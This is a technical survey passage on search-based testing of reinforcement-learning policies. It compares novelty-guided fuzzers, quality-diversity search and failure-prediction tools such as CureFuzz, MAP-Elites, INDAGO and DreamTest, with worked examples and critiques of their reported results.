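CureFuzz, by He and colleagues, scores each state with two small neural networks of the same design. The target network has random weights that never change. The predictor network learns to reproduce the target's output on the states that the policy visits. The novelty of a state $s$ is the squared difference between the target's output $T(s)$ and the predictor's output $P(s)$:

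$$E(s) = \lVert T(s) - P(s) \rVert^2$$

The target's output is meaningless in itself, but it is useful because the predictor matches it closely on states like those it was trained on and usually poorly on others.

Suppose the target's output is 0.8 for an upright walker and −0.5 for one that leans far back. After training on thousands of upright states, the predictor gives 0.79 for them, a squared error of 0.0001. It gives 0.3 for the first backward lean, a squared error of 0.64. Once the policy has leant back in several more episodes, the predictor gives −0.4 and the squared error falls to 0.01.

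He and colleagues adapted this from a technique that encourages policies to explore during training. Counting how often the policy visits each state would be simpler, but in a continuous space the policy almost never visits exactly the same state twice.

After running the policy on a mutant, CureFuzz does the following:

1. For each state in the episode, calculate the error, then train the predictor on that state.
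2. Average the errors to get the novelty $i$ of the episode.
3. Record the mutant if the episode failed. Otherwise, keep it if $i$ is above a threshold or the reward is lower than the parent's.
4. Pick the next seed with a probability proportional to its energy.

The energy combines novelty with the cumulative reward $r$ and the distance $d$ between the final states of two episodes that start almost identically:

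$$e^{-\alpha r} + e^{\beta i} + \gamma d$$

The scaling factors $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ matter a great deal. If they are positive, the novelty term is never below 1, because errors can't be negative, while the reward term is below 1 whenever the reward is positive. Low reward can therefore never count for more than novelty in a task with positive rewards. It can in Mountain Car, where the car loses one point per step. With $\alpha = 0.1$, a pass that takes 150 steps has a reward term of about 3.3 million, which would probably far outweigh the other two terms.

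Averaging also hides brief events. If 299 states have an error of 0.01 and one has an error of 1, the episode scores 0.013. An episode in which every state has an error of 0.02 scores higher, although none of its states is very unusual. The average also depends little on the order of the states, so a walker that sways at every step can score about the same as one that leans once and stays there.

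### CureFuzz without its novelty signal

He and colleagues tested CureFuzz on the five policies from the original MDPFuzz evaluation, for twelve hours each, with five repetitions. They then ran CureFuzz again without the novelty signal. The table gives the average number of failures.

| Policy | MDPFuzz | G-Model | CureFuzz | CureFuzz without novelty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CARLA, reinforcement learning | 120 | 158 | 295 | 46 |
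| CARLA, imitation of expert driving | 86 | 113 | 181 | 53 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 183 | 138 | 268 | 46 |
| Coop Navi | 52 | 185 | 85 | 29 |
| Two-legged walker | 126 | 281 | 658 | 367 |

CureFuzz found more failures with the novelty signal than without it, from 1.8 times as many on the walker to 6.4 times as many on the first CARLA policy. Speed can't explain the difference, because removing the signal saves time. The saving was small because all of CureFuzz's own calculations took only 5 to 11 milliseconds per test.

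This is stronger evidence for novelty than there has been for MDPFuzz's density signal. However, the ablation removed novelty from both picking seeds and keeping mutants, so it doesn't show which of the two mattered. As in the original test of MDPFuzz without density, the reduced version also had a smaller pool, which could explain part of the drop.

The reduced version may also have been an unusually weak search. It used low reward and the distance between final states, so it was similar to MDPFuzz without density. Mazouni and Gotlieb found that MDPFuzz without density usually did about as well as the full tool or better. Yet the reduced CureFuzz found far fewer failures than the full MDPFuzz on four of the five policies. Perhaps the remaining terms of the energy formula were badly scaled once novelty was removed. A comparison with random testing would have shown whether the reduced version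 was a sensible baseline, but He and colleagues didn't include one.

On the walker, the reduced version found almost three times as many failures as MDPFuzz, so novelty can't be the only reason for CureFuzz's lead there. Higher throughput probably also helped, since MDPFuzz's calculations took 0.97 seconds per test and CureFuzz's took 0.011. If an episode takes about 0.1 seconds, as it did on the computer Kang and colleagues used, CureFuzz could run nearly ten times as many tests. The comparison also used the published MDPFuzz code, in which Mazouni and Gotlieb later found serious errors, so the Coop Navi figures are especially doubtful.

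He and colleagues measured variety by dividing each dimension into 100 intervals and counting the cells that contain a failure. With novelty, the failures fell into 89 cells instead of 27 on the first CARLA policy, and 17 instead of 8 in the aircraft task. Although novelty is meant to increase variety, it increased the number of failures by a larger factor than the number of cells. Each occupied cell therefore held more failures on average, 3.3 instead of 1.7 on CARLA and about 16 instead of 6 in the aircraft task. New cells become harder to find as a search goes on, so it would be fairer to compare the same number of failures from each version.

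He and colleagues also used the failures to retrain the aircraft policy. A new run of CureFuzz then found 55 failures, 73% fewer than before. Pang and colleagues had achieved a similar reduction with failures from MDPFuzz, so there is no sign that CureFuzz's failures were more useful for repairing the policy, although each team measured the improvement with its own tool.

The main drawback of the signal is that the predictor has to train on every state of every episode. Kang and colleagues blame this training for the small number of tests that CureFuzz ran in their fast simulators, but He and colleagues found that the training added little overhead.

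### Stopping familiar episodes early

CureFuzz judges an episode only after it has ended. SeqDivFuzz, by Wang and colleagues, tries to recognise a familiar episode while it is still running. Kang and colleagues describe its main parts:

1. The fuzzer selects reference sequences of states, called golden sequences.
2. During a new episode, a Siamese network compares the states so far with the golden sequences. Such a network converts two inputs into short lists of numbers, using the same weights for both, and the distance between the lists measures how different the inputs are.
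3. A vote over several comparisons decides whether the episode is too similar. If so, the fuzzer stops it and moves on. Otherwise, the episode continues.

If the vote were a simple majority of five, for example, the fuzzer would stop an episode as soon as three comparisons rated it familiar.

Stopping early saves time but loses every failure that would have happened later in a stopped episode. Let $S$ be the share of simulation time saved and $L$ the share of failures lost. The number of failures found in a fixed time then changes by the factor

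$$\frac{1 - L}{1 - S}$$

so stopping pays only if $L$ is smaller than $S$. Suppose the fuzzer stops 60% of episodes a fifth of the way through, which saves 48% of the time. If it chose them at random and no failure happened before that point, it would lose 60% of the failures and find 23% fewer overall. To break even, the stopped episodes have to fail at most 80% as often as the average episode, and even less often once the time for the comparisons counts.

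An episode that starts like earlier ones may still end in failure. Every terrain for the two-legged walker starts with a flat stretch, so the first steps always look much the same, and a robot that trips near the far end may have walked normally until then. In Young and Pugeault's chaotic walker, two episodes with almost identical starts diverged only after about 50 steps. Waiting longer before stopping an episode would reduce the risk of cutting off one that would have failed, but would also save less time.

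The comparisons can take longer than the steps they save. In Kang and colleagues' walker test, SeqDivFuzz ran about a sixtieth as many tests as random testing in the same time. They tested the complete tool, so their results don't isolate the effect of early stopping.

A tester can also stop episodes because they seem safe, whether or not they are familiar. In *Fuzz Testing for Sequential Decision-making Model with Intervening Inert Sequences*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to recognise "inert" sequences of states and actions, which won't lead to a failure, and stopped episodes when these occurred. In four common test set-ups, their tool found between 16.7% and 54.5% more failures than a recent fuzzer in the same time, and the failures were more varied. By the formula above, stopping early can find more failures only if the time saved outweighs the failures missed. SeqDivFuzz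 would continue a new but harmless episode and stop one that follows a familiar route to a crash, whereas this rule would do the opposite.

### Generating tests that end in new states

Li, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Generative model-based testing on decision-making policies*, generate initial states with a diffusion model, the type of model behind many image generators. To train one, a programmer adds random noise to real examples in many small steps, and the model learns to reverse each step. It can then turn pure noise into a new example. Later papers call their tool G-Model. It works like this:

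1. Train the diffusion model on ordinary initial states.
2. Generate new initial states and run the policy from each.
3. Compare the final state of each episode with earlier final states.
4. Tune the diffusion model so that it more often generates initial states that lead to new final states, then return to step 2.

The guidance signal affects where new tests come from. A fuzzer that mutates a seed produces only initial states close to that seed, while a generator can propose an initial state anywhere in the state space.

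Li and colleagues expect the generator to produce valid tests because it learns from existing ones. This would be useful in CARLA, where an initial state has to meet many unstated constraints. But tuning moves the model away from its training data, and when Lin and colleagues used the tool, it proposed initial states outside the permitted ranges.

Li and colleagues tested G-Model on five benchmarks, including driving, aircraft collision avoidance and games. They report that it found more varied failures than the leading tools of the time and that retraining on those failures made the policies more robust. In the later comparison by He and colleagues, G-Model found more failures than MDPFuzz on every policy except the aircraft one. Those counts come from the complete tool, so the effect of the diffusion model can't be separated from that of seeking new final states.

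G-Model's best result was on Coop Navi, where it found 185 failures and CureFuzz found 85. He et al. plotted where the three agents were in these failures. G-Model's failures were mostly near the edges of the permitted area, while CureFuzz's were more spread out. They suggest combining the two tools because the tools search different areas. G-Model's failures could also be near the edges because the generator proposed positions outside the permitted area and the code moved them back inside.

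A final state is much easier to compare than a whole episode, but He et al. object that it leaves out everything that happened earlier. A walker that trips on a stair and one that steps into a pit may both end up lying on the ground in the same pose. Two uneventful walks can count as different because the robot covered different distances by step 300.

G-Model also has to retrain its diffusion model in every round. He and colleagues left it out of their timing comparison for this reason.

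### Novelty Search and MAP-Elites

Quality-diversity testing comes from evolutionary computing, where researchers use it to find many good solutions to one problem. Lehman and Stanley introduced Novelty Search, which rewards new behaviour and ignores how well a solution performs. Mouret and Clune's MAP-Elites sorts solutions by behaviour and keeps the best of each kind.

A search that ignores performance can succeed where a search for high performance gets stuck. *Quality with Just Enough Diversity in Evolutionary Policy Search* (Templier, Grillotti and colleagues, 2024) uses mazes in which a robot that doesn't reach the target scores higher the closer it gets by the end. A search that follows this score can get stuck behind a wall next to the target, because the way around the wall first leads away from the target. Robots that end up in many different places can serve as intermediate steps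 towards one that reaches the target. A search for low reward has the same problem when the path to a failure passes through initial states with higher rewards.

Searching for variety also leaves fewer runs for the most promising area. On a simulated walking task, Templier and colleagues found that MAP-Elites spread its runs evenly over many ways of walking, while a search that followed only the score used most of its runs on a few ways of walking and found a better walker.

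In *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning*, Mazouni, Gotlieb and their co-authors applied both algorithms to testing. The policy stays fixed and the search varies the initial state, which is the reverse of the usual setup. A good solution is a test in which the policy earns a low cumulative reward. The tester first chooses two measures of behaviour, such as how far the walker gets and how its body leans on average. These measures form a grid, and MAP-Elites keeps the test with the lowest reward in each cell.

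### A small grid by hand

Suppose the grid has three columns for the average lean of the body (back, upright and forward) and two rows for the distance covered (short and long). The search starts with two random terrains and then mutates stored ones.

| Test | Parent | Behaviour | Reward | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | None | Upright, long | 250 | Store |
| 2 | None | Forward, long | 210 | Store |
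| 3 | Test 1 | Upright, long | 230 | Replace test 1 |
| 4 | Test 2 | Forward, short | −60 (fall) | Store |
| 5 | Test 3 | Upright, long | 240 | Discard |
| 6 | Test 4 | Forward, short | −80 (fall) | Replace test 4 |
| 7 | Test 2 | Back, long | 260 | Store |
| 8 | Test 7 | Back, short | −90 (fall) | Store |

After eight tests, the grid looks like this:

| Distance | Leaning back | Upright | Leaning forward |
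| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long | Test 7 (260) | Test 3 (230) | Test 2 (210) |
| Short | Test 8 (−90) | Empty | Test 6 (−80) |

Test 7 shows the benefit of the grid. The low-reward rule would have discarded it because it earned more than its parent, 260 points against 210. MAP-Elites kept it because it was the first test with a backward lean, and mutating it led to a backward fall.

The grid also discards tests that could have been useful. If some terrains very close to test 1 make the robot fall, the search has lost its best starting point for finding them, just because test 3 earned 20 points less. The grid can lose failures too, and here it contains only two of the three falls the search found. MAP-Elites compares rewards, not verdicts, so a slow, safe run can even replace a crash that earned more. A tester should therefore record every failure separately.

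The size of the cells determines how much the search depends on reward. With a single cell, MAP-Elites keeps only the test with the lowest reward and becomes a form of hill climbing. With a very fine grid, nearly every test gets its own cell, so the search keeps almost all of them and reward hardly matters. Mazouni and Gotlieb used 50 intervals for each of two measures, which makes 2,500 cells for 5,000 tests. Six measures with the same intervals would make about 16 billion cells, so the tester has to choose just a few measures.

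Novelty Search measures novelty without a grid. In Mazouni and Gotlieb's version, a test's novelty is the average distance between its behaviour and the three nearest earlier behaviours. For Taxi, a behaviour is a pair of numbers, the actions before pick-up and the actions between pick-up and drop-off. Suppose earlier tests produced (10, 12), (11, 12), (10, 14) and (20, 25). A new test with (11, 13) is 1, 1.4 and 1.4 away from its three nearest neighbours, so its novelty is about 1.3. A test with (25, 20) has a novelty of about 13. The test with the higher novelty would get priority for mutation, whatever reward it earned.

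### Results on three tasks

*Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* gave each method 5,000 tests per task and repeated the experiments ten times. The table shows how many more or fewer failures each method found than random testing.

| Method | Two-legged walker | Lunar Lander | Taxi |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MAP-Elites | +30% | +206% | +12% |
| Novelty Search | +56% | +152% | −23% |
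| MDPFuzz | +17% | About the same | −27% |

Novelty Search uses neither reward nor sensitivity, so comparing it with random testing nearly isolates the effect of novelty. It also mutates old tests, but unguided mutation should do about as well as random testing. Novelty alone seems to have helped on the walker and Lunar Lander and hurt on Taxi. But the Lunar Lander results varied a lot between runs, probably because Novelty Search depends heavily on its first 100 tests.

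MAP-Elites adds reward as a guidance signal and was the only method to beat random testing on all three tasks. But it also differs from Novelty Search in how it stores tests and how many random tests it starts with. The study didn't include a version guided by reward without a grid, so it doesn't show how much the grid contributed.

The evidence that these methods find more kinds of failure is weaker than the evidence that they find more failures. On Lunar Lander, MAP-Elites filled 189% more cells with failures than random testing did, and Novelty Search filled 138% more. These increases are slightly smaller than the increases in the number of failures, so the average failure was no more likely to be of a new kind. On the walker, the extra failures didn't fill significantly more cells.

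Their advantage in faulty cells on Lunar Lander appeared only after about 2,000 tests. This fits Lin and colleagues' finding that, on the same task, a quality-diversity search needed about as many tests as random testing to find its first failure.

### The choice of behaviour measures

Mazouni and Gotlieb repeated the walker experiment with four pairs of behaviour measures. The measures came from an earlier list that includes distance, body angle, motor torque, hip angle, hip speed and how often both feet leave the ground. Depending on the pair, MAP-Elites found 11.5% to 30% more failures than random testing, while Novelty Search found anywhere from about 20% fewer to 90% more.

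The choice of measures therefore affected Novelty Search's results more than the choice between the two algorithms. This is a practical problem because a tester can't tell in advance which pair of measures will work well. Trying all four pairs takes four times as many tests, and reporting only the best one would make the method look better than it is. MAP-Elites is safer because its results also depend on reward, although that would presumably help less on tasks where every passing episode earns the same reward.

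The measures also have to be repeatable. Mazouni and Gotlieb fixed the simulator's random numbers so that each initial state always led to the same behaviour. Otherwise, the same test could land in a different cell each time. In a later article, Mazouni, Gotlieb and colleagues extend the method to random episodes and use them to define a general behaviour space that doesn't depend on the task, which could remove the need to choose measures by hand.

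### What counts as different

These methods can disagree about whether two tests are different, because they compare different things.

| Method | What it compares | Where it acts | Main costs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CureFuzz | Each state with those the predictor has trained on | Picking seeds and keeping mutants | Training on every state |
| SeqDivFuzz | The states so far with golden sequences | Ending a run early | Calculating similarity; failures lost in stopped episodes |
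| G-Model | The final state with earlier final states | Generating initial states | Retraining the generator in every round |
| MAP-Elites | Behaviour measures, sorted into cells | Picking seeds and keeping mutants | Choosing measures by hand; useful seeds discarded |
| Novelty Search | Behaviour measures, by distance | Picking seeds and keeping mutants | Choosing measures by hand; unstable results |

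Unlike Prior Random Testing, none of them compares the initial states directly. A search that spreads out its inputs can waste many tests on a single behaviour. The walker's terrain consists of 15 sections, each with one of four ground types. Suppose the robot always falls at a stump in the first section, before its rangefinder can detect anything beyond the second. The last 13 sections then have no effect, so 4¹³ terrains, about 67 million, produce the same fall. These terrains can be very different as inputs, but they lead to the same states, final states and behaviour, so none of the methods in the table would count the second such fall as new.

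Comparing states doesn't guarantee varied behaviour either. SeqDivFuzz compares states, but in Kang and colleagues' walker test its failures varied far more in input than in behaviour.

Varied behaviour can also end in one kind of crash. On Lunar Lander, Mazouni and Gotlieb described behaviour by the craft's position and vertical speed when it first touched the ground. MAP-Elites and Novelty Search found failures with many different touchdowns, but the final states of those failures were up to 30% closer together than with random testing. *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* says the craft probably landed in various places, then slid towards the pad and hit the same edge of the landscape. G-Model would count most of these failures as repeats. An engineer might agree if the edge is the problem, but would want to see all of them if the landings were at fault.

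## Predicted probability of failure as a guide

A failure predictor needs only the initial state, whereas every measure of novelty requires the tester to run the policy for at least part of an episode. Each prediction usually takes milliseconds, so a tester can score thousands of initial states and run the policy only from those with the highest predicted probability of failure.

The predictor can be quite inaccurate and still save many test runs. Suppose 10 of 1,000 candidates lead to failure, and 5 of those 10 are among the 20 with the highest scores. Running these 20 finds one failure for every four runs, 25 times the rate of random testing, although the predictor was wrong about 15 of them and missed half of the failures.

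Low reward guides a search only if near misses earn less than safe passes. A failure predictor works without that difference in reward because it learns from pass-or-fail verdicts. However, its training data must include failures, and a well-trained policy produces very few.

### Learning from weaker versions of the policy

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, took their examples from the policy's training. In one case, the policy kept a simulated humanoid standing. The humanoid fell about once in 110,000 episodes, so collecting 100 falls by random testing would have taken about 11 million episodes. It had fallen much more often under earlier versions of the policy, and those episodes were already recorded.

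They trained a neural network on the recorded initial states and outcomes, leaving out episodes from the start of the policy's training, when it failed very often. The network also received the point in training at which each episode took place. To choose a test, they drew 10,000 random initial states, ran the policy from the one with the highest predicted probability of failure, and repeated this with new draws until the policy failed. For a second task, driving on a race track, they drew 1,000 at a time.

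A simple model shows why weaker versions can help. Suppose the failure probability is a product of two factors,

$$f(x, \theta) = g(x)\,h(\theta)$$

where $g(x)$ is the difficulty of initial state $x$ and $h(\theta)$ is the weakness of version $\theta$ of the policy. A version that fails 100 times as often provides 100 times as many examples for learning $g$. The predictor may misjudge $h$ for the final version, but that multiplies every score by the same number and leaves the ranking unchanged. Real policies don't follow this formula exactly, and Uesato and colleagues say that the approach isn't enough if the final policy fails in completely different ways from the earlier versions.

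For the median of five humanoid policies, the predictor needed 33 episodes to find a failure, compared with 110,000 for random testing. For driving, it needed 5 instead of 1,000. The median reduction in episodes was 3,100-fold for the humanoids and 198-fold for driving, compared with the twofold reduction that evenly spread tests can achieve without information about where failures lie. Computing time, including the time to train the predictor, fell 61-fold for the humanoids and 27-fold for driving.

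A simpler method is to replay the initial states that caused failures during training, starting with the most recent. On the humanoid, this took a median of about 10,000 episodes to find a failure. For one of the five policies it found no failures, because the policy had learned to handle those initial states but still failed from others.

### Estimating the failure rate from guided tests

Uesato and colleagues also use their predictor to estimate how often a policy fails, correcting for the uneven choice of initial states with importance sampling. They draw random initial states and accept each one for testing with probability $\sqrt{f(x)}$, where $f(x)$ is its predicted failure probability. After $n$ tests, the estimated failure rate is

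$$\hat{p} = \frac{Z}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{c_i}{\sqrt{f(x_i)}}$$

where $c_i$ is 1 if test $i$ failed and 0 if it passed, and $Z$ is the average of $\sqrt{f}$ over random initial states.

Suppose 1% of initial states are hard, with a failure probability of 0.25, and the rest are easy, with a failure probability of 0.0001. The method accepts half of the hard states and 1% of the easy ones, so about a third of its tests start from hard states. To correct for this uneven testing, each failure from an easy state counts 50 times as much as one from a hard state. The estimate is correct on average even if the predictor is wrong, as long as it gives no state a score of zero. But if the predictor rates a dangerous state as easy, a single failure from that state can change the estimate a lot.

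For driving, this method needed 750 episodes to estimate the true failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% probability, while random testing needed 11,000. For the humanoid, it needed 15,000 episodes, while random testing needed 510,000.

### Predicting failure from abstract states

*A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2022) introduced STARLA, which searches for whole failing episodes instead of initial states. It first combines states into one abstract state if the policy's estimates of future reward for each action are about the same. For example, if estimates are rounded up to multiples of 10, a state with estimates of 52 and 47 for two actions is grouped with a state with estimates of 58 and 41, because both pairs become 60 and 50. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, then predicts failure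 from which abstract states occur in an episode, ignoring their order.

The forest learns from random runs of the final policy and from training episodes. STARLA is more likely to include later training episodes because the earlier ones may not match the final policy. The 10,000th episode is ten times as likely to be included as the 1,000th.

STARLA uses a genetic algorithm to search for episodes with a high predicted failure probability, a low cumulative reward, or actions that the policy barely preferred to the alternatives. It creates new episodes without a simulator by joining the beginning of one episode to the end of another at a shared abstract state, so it must run the new episodes at the end to check them. If the policy chooses an unexpected action during this check, STARLA replaces the state the policy observes with the stored one, so some of the failures may depend on the policy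 seeing a slightly wrong state.

For the same number of executed episodes, STARLA found 2,367 failures on Cart Pole, compared with 1,789 for random testing, and 466 on Mountain Car, compared with 390. Counting the random runs that STARLA needs to start its search reduces its lead from 32% to 25% on Cart Pole and from 19% to 11% on Mountain Car. The Cart Pole policy failed in a third of the random episodes, so this is weak evidence about policies that rarely fail. The comparison also doesn't separate the predictor's effect from that of the other two objectives.

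### Searching for the highest prediction

*Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models* (Biagiola and Tonella, 2023) replaces the random draws of Uesato and colleagues with a search. The paper's tool, INDAGO, trains a small neural network on the initial states and outcomes in the training log. It then uses hill climbing or a genetic algorithm to find an initial state with a high predicted failure probability, and only then runs the simulator. To choose a mutation, INDAGO calculates how strongly each number in the initial state affects the prediction. For example, it increases the heading angle if that would raise the predicted probability the most.

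The table shows the average number of failures among 100 proposed initial states. Both searches use these targeted mutations.

| Method | Search starts from | Parking | Humanoid | Driving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random testing | No search | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Highest prediction among random draws | No search | 13 | 1 | 5 |
| Hill climbing | Random initial states | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Hill climbing | Recorded failures | 13 | 3 | 11 |
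| Genetic algorithm | Random initial states | 8 | 1 | 5 |
| Genetic algorithm | Recorded failures | 27 | 4 | 42 |

The predictor was useful even though it was inaccurate. On parking, only 24% of the episodes it labelled as failures had failed, and it identified 17% of the failures.

Searching from random initial states did no better than ranking random draws, except with hill climbing on the humanoid. Search may not have helped elsewhere because maximizing the predicted probability of failure also favors initial states that the predictor wrongly rates as very dangerous. The humanoid's initial state has 47 continuous numbers, and Biagiola and Tonella suggest that random draws seldom reach the challenging states in such a large space.

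INDAGO-Nexus adds distance from the tests already selected as a second objective. Besides its gain on parking, it found a median of 5.5 kinds of failure on the driving task, compared with 3 for INDAGO. On the humanoid, both found one kind. *The Pursuit of Diversity* also compares two ways of choosing each test from the best candidates. With distance measured by clustering, choosing a compromise between the two objectives produced 10 failures of 7 kinds on parking. Choosing only the highest predicted probability produced fewer failures overall, 7 of 4 kinds.

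### Searches that start from known failures

On parking and driving, INDAGO's genetic algorithm found far more failures when it started from recorded failures. But some of the failures it found may have been the recorded ones. The predictor learned from them, so it is likely to give them high scores, and a genetic algorithm keeps its highest-scoring members. If no mutant scores higher, the search returns a recorded failure unchanged, and if the policy fails on it again, it is counted as a found failure even though the tester already knew about it.

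Xu and colleagues measured this effect on DonkeyCar, a driving task like INDAGO's. Using DreamTest's predictions, a genetic algorithm that started from recorded failures produced an average of 36.8 failures in 50 tests, but 33.0 were exact copies of failures in the log and only 3.8 were new. Ranking random draws with the same predictor found 12.2 new failures, so comparing total failures would have made the genetic algorithm look better even though it found fewer new ones.

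Biagiola and Tonella did not exclude such copies, so their count of 42 on the driving task may consist largely of known failures. They also compared INDAGO with plain replay of recorded failures. On parking, replay found 31 failures, more than hill climbing (13) or the genetic algorithm (27). They argue that replay and search complement each other because most clusters of similar failures came mainly from one of the two. For hill climbing on parking, the purity of the clusters was 60%, but randomly mixing its 13 failures with the 31 from replay would give about 58%. The evidence is better for the genetic algorithm, with a purity of 82% where random mixing would give about 50%.

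A separate experiment gives clearer evidence that INDAGO can find new failures. Biagiola and Tonella trained policies on easier versions of the tasks, so that replay was of little use, and started hill climbing from random initial states. They also replaced the pass-or-fail predictor with one that estimates how close an episode comes to failure, for example from the humanoid's height. This version found 3 failures on parking, 12 on the humanoid and 10 on driving, while replay found 1, 1 and 2.

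### Outdated failure labels

The training log records what earlier versions of the policy did, which is why the failure rate on parking fell from 2.6% to 1.4% when Xu and colleagues reran the recorded initial states with the final policy. Of the 4,547 initial states, the final policy passed 71 that were logged as failures and failed 20 that were logged as passes.

The overall failure rate can change little even when many individual results change. On the humanoid, it fell only from 7.0% to 6.6% because 439 failures became passes while 406 passes became failures. On DonkeyCar, 227 failures became passes and 291 passes became failures, and the rate rose from 11.5% to 12.8%. Combining these changes with the recorded failure rates gives the approximate shares below.

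| Task | Recorded failures that failed again | Recorded passes that now failed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parking | 40% | 0.5% |
| Humanoid | 41% | 4% |
| DonkeyCar | 62% | 6% |

Old failures resemble present ones only to a degree. In parking, a start recorded as a failure was still about 90 times as likely to fail as one recorded as a pass, so the log is useful for ranking. Yet most of the recorded parking failures no longer failed, and more than half of the humanoid's present failures were starts that the log listed as passes. Some of the changes on the humanoid and DonkeyCar may be due to chance, because Xu and colleagues ran each start only once and Biagiola and Tonella describe both simulators as non-deterministic.

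### How DreamTest imagines an episode

INDAGO's predictor goes directly from the initial state to a verdict. DreamTest, the tool by Xu and colleagues, also learns from the states and actions recorded at every step. It uses a world model, a neural network that predicts how the environment will change after each action. For each candidate, DreamTest does the following:

1. It converts the initial state into the starting values of the network's memory and adds a random component, so the same start can lead to different imagined episodes.
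2. It predicts the action that the policy would take.
3. It updates the memory using that action and the initial state. This keeps information such as the shape of the road available throughout the episode.
4. It predicts how likely the episode is to end at this step and whether that ending would be a failure.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until the episode has almost certainly ended or reaches a time limit.

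DreamTest doesn't run the simulator or the policy during this process, since the network has learned to imitate both.

Let $\hat{d}_t$ be the predicted probability that an episode ends at step $t$ if it gets that far, and $\hat{y}_t$ the predicted probability of failure at that step. The score of one imagined episode is

$$s = \sum_t \left[\prod_{j<t} (1 - \hat{d}_j)\right] \hat{d}_t\, \hat{y}_t$$

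The product in brackets is the probability that the episode reaches step $t$. DreamTest averages the scores of several imagined episodes. For example, an episode of three steps might look like this:

| Step | Chance of ending if reached | Overall chance of ending here | Predicted failure | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 0.2 | 0.020 |
| 2 | 50% | 45% | 0.8 | 0.360 |
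| 3 | 100% | 45% | 0.1 | 0.045 |

The weighted score is 0.425. The highest prediction alone would give 0.8, and the last prediction 0.1. The weighting is useful because the network learned to predict failure from only the final steps of recorded episodes, so its predictions matter only where an episode is likely to end.

### Accuracy on three tasks

Xu and colleagues tested DreamTest on parking a car, keeping a humanoid upright for 300 steps and driving DonkeyCar from camera images. They compared it with five predictors that use only the initial state, including INDAGO's. Their main measure was the area under the precision–recall curve, which is high if failures are near the top of the ranking. A random ranking scores about the failure rate, and a perfect one scores 1. The table uses the outcomes from the final policy.

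| Task | Random ranking | Best earlier predictor | DreamTest | Gain over best earlier predictor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parking | 0.014 | 0.061 | 0.120 | 97% |
| Humanoid | 0.066 | 0.177 | 0.198 | 12% |
| DonkeyCar | 0.128 | 0.304 | 0.422 | 39% |

The humanoid gain was not statistically significant. With the old labels from the log, the gains would have been 111%, 18% and 49%, which overstates DreamTest's lead. DreamTest also had the best average score on five sets of unusual initial states, such as roads with sharper curves, but its lead over the best alternative was not significant on two of them.

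### New failures in 50 simulator runs

For test generation, Xu and colleagues combined each predictor with ranking, a genetic algorithm and, where possible, hill climbing. Each combination proposed 50 initial states, and they counted only failures that were not already in the log. The best results came from averaging the predictions of ten separately trained models:

| Task | Best DreamTest combination | Best other combination | Gain |
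| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parking | 14.5 (hill climbing) | 11.2 | 29% |
| Humanoid | 21.5 (ranking) | 17.6 | 22% |
| DonkeyCar | 12.2 (ranking) | 6.8 | 79% |

The humanoid gain could again be due to chance (p = 0.10). These figures also use the best search for each predictor, which a tester wouldn't know in advance. With ranking, DreamTest found 6.6 new failures on parking, fewer than the 11.2 that an INDAGO-style predictor found with a genetic algorithm. In May 2026, a later version of INDAGO-Nexus compared five kinds of predictor and likewise found that the best one depended on the task.

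Averaging ten models finds many more failures on some tasks. On the humanoid, DreamTest with ranking found 21.5 new failures with ten models, compared with 12.7 with a single model.

### What the imagined steps contribute

To test whether imagining episodes helps, Xu and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict failure from the world model's representation of the initial state, without imagining an episode. The classifier still benefited from the same step-by-step records. The researchers also tried shorter episodes and other ways of calculating the score. The table gives the area under the precision–recall curve with the old labels.

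| Version | Parking | Humanoid | DonkeyCar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full DreamTest | 0.156 | 0.210 | 0.393 |
| No imagined episode | 0.121 | 0.205 | 0.177 |
| First half of the episode only | 0.126 | 0.115 | 0.293 |
| Average prediction over all steps | 0.127 | 0.164 | 0.155 |
| Highest prediction of any step | 0.039 | 0.191 | 0.217 |
| One imagined episode instead of several | 0.121 | 0.187 | 0.283 |

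Imagining the episode more than doubled the score on DonkeyCar but barely changed it on the humanoid. Xu and colleagues suggest that the humanoid's starting pose largely determines whether it falls, while the car's success depends on a long series of decisions.

The results for shortened episodes are harder to interpret. On the humanoid, imagining half an episode was much worse than imagining none. This may be because the network has to predict failure from an unfinished episode, although it learned to do so only from final steps. The ablations also measure accuracy, not the number of failures found, and the DonkeyCar results with the genetic algorithm show that an accurate predictor doesn't always lead to more new failures.

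The imagined episodes don't have to be very realistic. An imagined car sometimes continues past the point where the real one crashed, but this does little harm if dangerous roads still get a higher predicted probability of failure than safe ones.

### When a predictor is available and worth training

A predictor needs a record of initial states and outcomes, and DreamTest also needs the states, actions and rewards at every step. Reinforcement learning produces this information, but the developer has to save it and pass it to the tester. Training a policy only by imitating expert drivers produces no record of the policy's own failures. If training always started from the same state, the tester also can't use the log to learn which initial states are dangerous.

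Testers without a log can collect examples by running the final policy, which also avoids outdated labels. If the policy fails in 1.6% of episodes, collecting 100 failures takes about 6,250 runs. This isn't practical for the humanoid that fell once in 110,000 episodes.

Even with a log, a predictor saves time only if the simulator is slow enough. Training ten DreamTest models for parking takes about 200 minutes. If one simulator run takes 30 seconds, developers could run 400 random tests in that time and, at a failure rate of 1.4%, find about 6 failures, fewer than the 14.5 new ones DreamTest found in 50 runs. If a run takes 0.1 seconds, they could run 120,000 random tests and find about 1,700 failures. Developers can reuse the trained models in later searches, but each time they retrain the policy, more of the recorded outcomes may become outdated.

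## Six methods compared under one budget

Most of the results so far come from papers that introduce a tool and compare it with one or two others. Each paper used its own policies, computers and time limits, so the numbers are hard to combine. In July 2026, Kang and colleagues published a broader comparison. They used the same hardware to run random testing and five tools: MDPFuzz, CureFuzz, G-Model, SeqDivFuzz and QDFuzz, their name for the quality-diversity search. None of the five uses a failure predictor.

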